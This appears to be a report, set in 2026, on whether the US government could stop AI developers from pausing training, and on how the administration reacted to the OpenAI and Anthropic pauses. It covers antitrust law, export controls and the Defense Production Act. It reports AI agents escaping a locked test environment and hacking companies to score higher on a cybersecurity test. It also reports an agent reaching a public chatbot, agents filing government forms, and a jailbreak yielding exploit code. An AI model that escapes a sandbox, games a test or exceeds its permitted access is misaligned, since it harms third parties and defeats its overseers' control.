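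Part-ownership does not always give a government control. When the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters, so the stake gave it little say over what Intel makes. Its "golden share" in US Steel, a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel in June 2025, is much more useful for keeping production going, because it gives the president a veto over several decisions, including some plant closures. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary said that Trump would use the veto.

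A golden share in the California company could include a similar veto over suspending a training run. The president would then have a contractual right to object without stretching an emergency law. He could probably obtain such a share only when the company needed something from him, such as money or approval for a merger. Even with the veto, he could not make the managers carry out the run well.

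### Could the president take the company over?

Truman tried something close to this in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no such power. The majority held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and Congress had in 1947 rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes.

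The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government had not used it and told the court that it was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power and the Act's power to settle labour disputes expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A president who used the Act to seize a developer today would have a weaker legal basis than Truman could have had.

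The Selective Service Act of 1948 also lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses certain military orders. This provision applies to goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. An unfinished commercial model does not easily fit that description, though a version built for the Pentagon might come closer.

*Youngstown* restricts a president much more when he sends an official to run a private company than when he tells federal agencies what to buy. Anthropic cited the case against Trump's order that federal agencies stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim because Anthropic had not shown that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, but the company won on other grounds.

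Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation, which for a leading developer would be an enormous sum. The vote would also take time, and officials worried about a three-month lead might think they couldn't wait. Nationalisation makes more sense as a lasting change in who controls advanced AI than as a way to end a particular pause.

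### Compelled work as compelled speech

A developer ordered to resume could also argue that the government was forcing it to speak. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites with a message she rejected. Some lower courts have recognised computer code as a form of speech.

In 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the Federal Bureau of Investigation unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple argued that the order compelled both speech and labour. The court never ruled on these arguments, because the bureau found an outside party who could unlock the phone and dropped its request.

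The free-speech argument would be strongest against an order to change what a model will say or refuse to say, since that resembles an editorial choice. It is weaker against an order to keep a training run going. The government would say that it cared about the product's abilities and not its message. The company could answer that training also involves choosing the data and the behaviour to reward. A court might well protect those choices and still allow an order to finish the technical work, if the two can be separated.

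### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

The California company can stop alone without breaking antitrust law. The law becomes a problem if its chief executive proposes to a competitor that both stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to hold back a product is close to the standard example of a cartel. Individuals risk up to ten years in prison, and companies risk fines of $100 million or more. Customers who suffer losses can sue for three times the damage.

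Concern for safety is a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement to slow down research can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled.

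Unlike the carmakers, who were accused of delaying something that would have protected the public, AI developers would be delaying something they considered dangerous. A court might therefore be more sympathetic to a narrow, temporary and public agreement and weigh its benefits against its effects on competition, but few company lawyers would advise a client to rely on that.

Even a public offer to stop if others do could lead to an investigation if officials saw it as an invitation to collude. But companies may jointly ask the government to make them all pause, because the law protects such petitions even when the petitioners would benefit.

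Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the Justice Department can state in writing that it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement. Such a letter lowers the companies' legal risk, but customers can still sue. The Defense Production Act provides a fuller defence for companies that make a *voluntary agreement* at the government's invitation, and that part of the Act does not expire. The president must first find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

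The administration used this power in 2026 to let munitions makers increase production by cooperating in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. To use the power for a pause, a president would have to accept that an uncontrolled model threatens national defence more than a delay does. The agreement would also have to specify what each company would stop, for how long and who would check.

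The time needed to arrange an exemption is a further obstacle. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the official in charge of the munitions agreement had been working on it since about September of the previous year. Defense Daily put the total at nine months. An exemption that took as long would arrive seven months after the end of a two-month pause, so it would help developers only if the government had prepared it before anyone found a warning sign.

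### Who would do the work?

Every form of compulsion applies to the company before it affects the engineers. The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude, and an employee who objects to an order can resign. Truman's seizure of the steel mills worked for a while because the steelworkers agreed to stay on the job, expecting the government to give them a raise. After the Supreme Court returned the mills to their owners, the workers struck for 53 days.

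Government pressure is easier to resist in research than in steelmaking. An official can count tons of steel, but he cannot easily tell whether a training run is going badly because the problem is hard or because the staff have stopped trying. The few people who could tell him mostly work for the company or its competitors. The danger is greatest if those who took the warning sign seriously leave, because the run would then continue without them.

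Officials would usually do better to turn to another developer. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But finding another vendor for an existing service is easier than replacing a leading research team, and a competitor might need months to match the model of a developer that had stopped work.

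A competitor's staff may also have doubts. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. OpenAI still did business with the Pentagon. Officials who want the work to continue may need only a competitor with willing management, as long as its engineers have not seen the same thing in their own tests.

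## How did Washington respond when developers paused or asked to slow down?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their most advanced work, and their chief executives asked for help slowing the whole industry down. One current and one former adviser to President Trump replied that any worried company was free to stop. Trump rejected a general slowdown.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

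On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted its researchers' access to it.

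OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that, for two weeks, it had stopped some of the reinforcement learning (training with rewards) that prepares models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said this came at a "real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. On 28 September OpenAI also said it had delayed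 the release of its latest model because its researchers were worried about safety.

Anthropic announced its own halt on 30 November. Dario Amodei said pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wanted the time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article but one that quotes his essay at length.

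The halt was partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. They rose by more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The shares had fallen the week before, and investors may have been reacting to other news, but they evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

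### What the companies wanted from the government

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, published a statement. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors.

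They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them, and did not want a pause.

Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

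Trump's first response was fairly mild. On 29 July he said his administration was weighing controls on AI after the Hugging Face breach but had to balance them against staying ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

Amodei asked for more on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had assigned it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

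He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

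Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also had an answer for officials who ask what a company would learn from a delay. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

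Amodei most needed Washington's help with the agreement among developers. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could work together on safety. He also wanted to keep the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed limits on chip sales to China, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation.

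Several rivals supported him. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

Their ideas differed, however. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes. Withholding capabilities would not have stopped OpenAI's July breach, which happened during an internal test. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Musk nor Altman had fully endorsed the plan.

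### "Whoever wins with AI wins"

Reporters asked Trump about the proposal on 13 September at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who he said were raising dangers that would never materialise.

The next day Trump called the fears "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia. He asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (quoted in ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026).

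Trump was exhorting people in these remarks, but he aimed them at those who wanted the government to slow everyone down. He did not name a company that had paused and tell it to resume work.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, posted on 13 September that if a company found its unreleased models frightening enough to slow down, he supported its "decision to be responsible". But he said it should "stop pretending" it needed "anyone else's permission". He thought the companies wanted rules that would hobble newer competitors. He also suspected that they had a selfish reason for caution, because a developer could face enormous compensation claims if its product made a damaging cyberattack possible.

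Sacks had objected in August to an industry regulator that would test and approve models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic article, quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American licensing offices known for their queues. He predicted that such a regulator would lead to China winning. He therefore approved of voluntary caution but not of the government requiring it of everyone.

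Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, gave much the same answer on Fox News Sunday on 20 September. According to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, he said a company that believed its technology was unsafe should stop and did not need anyone to force it. He added that the government had enough tools to handle such problems and had used them before. It had in fact restricted the release of several models that summer.

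Sacks and Kratsios did not quite address what the companies had asked for. Amodei wanted permission to slow down together with his competitors, which antitrust law makes risky. If the danger comes from the whole industry, a company that stops alone removes only its own share of it.

### An accord on controls

On 29 September, the day the heads of the leading AI companies had lunch at the White House, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* also reports his view that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place".

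His promise concerned what the government would do to the companies, which were still free to restrain themselves. Altman said on television the same day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had announced its delayed release the day before, and its president, Greg Brockman, was at the lunch. The Korea Times' account of the day contains no complaint from Trump about the delay.

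Trump also said the companies had signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the accord would effectively let the industry police itself. Amodei later credited it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX to set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

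- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for checking that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

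A company could meet all these deadlines while training as fast as before. But such controls could make a later halt more likely, because an auditor may find a warning sign that the staff missed or played down. The accord also shows that the White House could bring competitors together and get them to accept common safety measures within weeks of deciding to try. It chose to do this for monitoring but not for the pace of development.

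### The Super Intelligence Force

On 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control. On 4 October he launched the Super Intelligence Force, apparently the same body under a new name, and put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. By then he described its purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in what he now called super intelligence, and protecting the interests of all Americans.

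Hindustan Times reports that the three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. Michael and Hegseth had led the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic earlier in the year, so if the company wanted official help with a halt, it would have to persuade some of the people who had tried hardest to make it yield.

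The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began on 4 October. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts by AI systems to get round their safeguards. The report is also to cover standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation.

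Officials now learn of a warning sign mostly when a company chooses to tell them. If the law required companies to report these signs, companies could no longer stop work quietly, and officials could object sooner. But officials could also recognise a danger that the company would rather ignore.

Clayton's remarks suggest that he wants both oversight and speed. On 17 October he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). He also wanted candid talks with developers that kept officials informed without "holding people back from making these developments". House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubted that a task force would bring lasting protection. Trahan pointed out that Congress had not authorised it.

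### After the midterms

The Democrats swept the November midterm elections. Share prices fell soon afterwards, with Nvidia down 9.3 per cent in a day and AMD down 17.3 per cent. NDTV (2026) attributes the fall to investors' fear of more scrutiny of data centres and slower expansion.

The election results could not change the law immediately, since the new members take their seats only in January and Trump can veto their bills. Ritesh Malik, an investor quoted by NDTV, expects hearings and tougher oversight but thinks sweeping new laws are unlikely before 2029. The Business Times says the elections made safety legislation more likely.

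Trump did not change course. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he described AI as "almost completely good" with some bad elements that needed careful management. But he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow anything that stifled the technology. Business Standard reported that his government had tightened controls on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips only days earlier.

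Eleven days later Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days and to give the government power to halt a model that had become too powerful to contain.

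In response to the suggestion that companies should act responsibly on their own, he also wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". He thought legal liability was useful but would not ensure safety by itself.

OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later. Altman and Brockman wanted limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards each time a model passes a new threshold. They said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. They also expected governments to become more interested in the most powerful systems because of national security and competitiveness, according to InfoCom.

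If two companies cannot see whether the other has stopped, both may keep going indefinitely, as in the slow-detection case that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Embedded evaluators could help because they would know what each company is really training. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

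The White House does not appear to have replied publicly to either essay. When its officials met the companies three days later, its statement covered auditors, controls and the security of encryption. CNA's account of the statement does not mention Anthropic's delay or Amodei's speed limit.

### Did officials tell anyone to resume?

None of the public replies described here contains an order to resume work, and Sacks and Kratsios said the opposite. Clayton did describe one direct instruction to a developer, but it was a demand for more care. He said that after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, the government immediately told the company to help those affected fix their systems and to keep it from happening again.

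The public statements show that the administration did not openly fight these halts, but it might well have demanded in private that developers resume. Reporters know that Altman discussed slowing down with White House officials only because he told them, and his account does not include what the officials said. A company in the middle of a lawsuit or a stock-market listing would have particular reason not to disclose such a demand.

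OpenAI and Anthropic continued to pause or delay work after Trump's remarks. OpenAI's September pause and its delayed release both came after he called the fears a hoax, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after his speech in Shenzhen.

### Free to stop alone

One interpretation of these months is that the government left its AI champions free to slow down. No official publicly threatened OpenAI with losing a contract for pausing, and OpenAI signed the president's accord the day after announcing a delayed release. Anthropic was still in its legal fight with the Pentagon, but that had begun long before it delayed pretraining.

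The other reading is that the government pushed developers to keep going by refusing the coordination that would have made a longer pause practical. By 3 December, the developers' main requests had produced the following results.

| What developers asked for | First asked in | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Help in building international tools to control the pace of AI | July | Agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents |
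| An antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety | September | Offered none in the replies described here |
| A legal duty on every frontier developer to admit independent evaluators | September | Obtained voluntary promises of outside auditors |
| A legal wait before a new model may help build its successors | November | Trump had already rejected "robust regulation" |

The invented example shows how much such help could improve a company's result. If the loss from a catastrophe is C = 5, a player that halts while its rival continues gets −0.41, slightly worse than the −0.325 it would get if both continued. If both halt, each gets 0.5. A company in this position gains nothing from being free to stop alone, but an agreement to stop together would improve its result by 0.825 compared with both continuing.

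The objection that declining to help is not the same as pushing, since every government turns down most of what companies ask for, is stronger for the international tools than for the waiver, because antitrust law is the government's own rule. When an official tells companies to stop by themselves while that rule stays in force, he leaves them the harder way of stopping and blocks the easier one, which is to agree to stop together.

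The administration still had reasonable grounds to hesitate. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the American frontier models, and they wanted permission to agree to limit their own progress. Such an agreement might hurt newer competitors even if the motive was safety. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan would let established developers write the rules. He also said that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to halt it.

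The companies had not proposed a joint halt to the president either. The signatories of the July letter wanted tools for the future. Amodei said in September that pacing did not mean halting, and in November he still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a point on which he and Trump largely agree.

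The government exerted pressure, in the broad sense used here, by refusing to help rivals slow down together. The pressure was weak and did not prevent the halts that companies attempted, though it may have kept them short. OpenAI complained that halting hurt it competitively, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither has said how long their company's halt would have lasted if the others had stopped too.

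### Why the halts were easy to tolerate

Anthropic's six-week pause set the United States back very little. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Even if every American developer had stopped with Anthropic, the delay would have used up between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead. The two-month pause in the California case would use up two-thirds of a three-month lead.

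The other developers did not stop either. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. An official worried about China could let Anthropic take its time, because a domestic competitor was carrying on without needing encouragement.

Public opinion also made it politically awkward to attack a cautious company. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by NDTV, 73 per cent of Americans said technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. A president facing midterm elections had little to gain by ordering a company to take more risk.

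Above all, Trump believed the United States was winning. "We're leading by a lot," he said on 29 September, and he gave this as his reason for not wanting to cooperate much with China: "Why would I want to do anything?" The writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thought Amodei's plan need not endanger the Western lead because China was too far behind.

Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a government with a comfortable lead has less reason to resist a halt, so Trump's tolerance in 2026 is a poor guide to what he would do in a close race. He considered the danger a hoax and the lead large, so he could accept a short delay. If he then learned from intelligence reports that China had caught up, he would still consider the danger a hoax, and he would think a company that wanted to stop for six months was letting China win.

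## When has national security led Washington to hold developers back?

In June, the administration forced an AI company to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release, citing national security. In September, it declined to help that company and others slow down together. Officials also cite national security as a reason to stay ahead of China.

Officials were mainly worried about hacking. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that experts thought could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The company itself first limited Mythos to selected partners so that they could secure critical software before anyone attacked it.

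### Testing without a veto

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

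The agreements gave officials information but no veto. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could still affect how and when a model came out.

The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested going much further. He said the administration was studying a process that would let developers release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". That evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was vaguer, saying the administration wanted "the best and safest tech" in use quickly, according to Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026).

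Even Hassett's comparison to drug approval was about release, since a drug company needs approval to sell a drug but not to invent one.

### The order Trump would not sign

By the third week of May, officials had spent weeks negotiating an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) describes a draft that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they were in favour.

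Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. One of its sources said Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster. Semafor reports that the three men found allies in the vice president's office and on Hassett's own council. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another reason for the postponement, saying several chief executives could not make the ceremony.

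All of these accounts could be true, and the lead over China may have been either Trump's real reason or the most presentable one. It was a weak argument against this particular order, because companies could have ignored the scheme. A company that used the full 90 days could have kept training its next model while officials tested the last one, so it would have lost three months of sales but little or no progress in the laboratory.

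The order survived. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, after months of debate inside the administration between people worried about cyberattacks and people worried about burdening industry, as A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) recounts. The text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up the following process:

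- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on classified tests of their hacking ability.
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

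The order also states that this section does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

The change from 90 days to 30 may be a smaller victory for the order's opponents than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. The 90-day period ended at release, while the 30-day period ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. The argument about competition with China on 21 May delayed the order by twelve days and may have softened its text.

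### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for every customer.

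Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

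His letter was an "is informed" notice, by which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The regulation he cited deals with military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but his order covered all foreigners, whatever their country or occupation.

The legal basis was shaky. Export law covers sending technology abroad and also "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why using a chatbot may count as neither. The user receives answers but not the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the working model. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

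Commerce could reply that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as having it, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. But the rules on release to foreigners in the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

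### What had gone wrong, and what fixed it

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

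Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

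Retaliation may also explain the June order, given the Pentagon's earlier campaign against Anthropic. The government ordered Anthropic to act within hours over a fairly ordinary jailbreak, but only asked OpenAI to limit its next model. Retaliation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because OpenAI was on good terms with the administration and still had to wait.

The suspension ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

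By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming work. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help test them and a "significant" share of its computing power for government testing and research.

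If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the classifier removed little danger. The government's main gain was then closer access to future models. If the officials' worry was justified, they got a fix within three weeks. Either way, Anthropic did not have to delay or weaken its next model.

### OpenAI's guest list

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under an access list managed by the government, which approved customers one by one.

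Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse such a request, but it had just seen a competitor's models go offline because of Lutnick's letter. Kessler made the connection himself in July, when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's order. The order disclaimed any power to require a licence, but ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick required one under a different law.

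### A quarrel among people who all want to beat China

Sacks, who had helped to stop the order in May, thought the June restrictions betrayed the president's own plan. He wrote that Trump had declared a year earlier that America would win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes a movement splitting over whether security concerns should outweigh the need to keep American companies ahead. It also cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If those results are correct, withholding an American model deprives China of less than Lutnick supposed.

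Members of Congress objected more to the method. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the department had compared Fable 5 with other public models, and whether it had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily before ordering it to. They also asked whether it had skipped an interagency process and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the government adds an emerging technology to its controls.

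Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators followed on 3 August with nine questions for the administration (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked what standards officials used, which laws they relied on and how a company could appeal. They also asked about changes that officials demand informally while hinting at export controls. A government could use the same method to make a reluctant developer continue.

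The senators shared Sacks's fear of China, but he wanted fewer restrictions, while they wanted Congress to write predictable ones. They argued that customers who cannot rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the Fable suspension. That increase shows what investors expected, but it does not show that customers switched.

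In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, although erratic policy in Washington has made the problem worse.

The administration announced that day that it had finished designing the voluntary framework, but did not publish it. Companies therefore knew that the government might restrict a model, but not what would lead to a restriction.

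### Why a restriction can leave training alone

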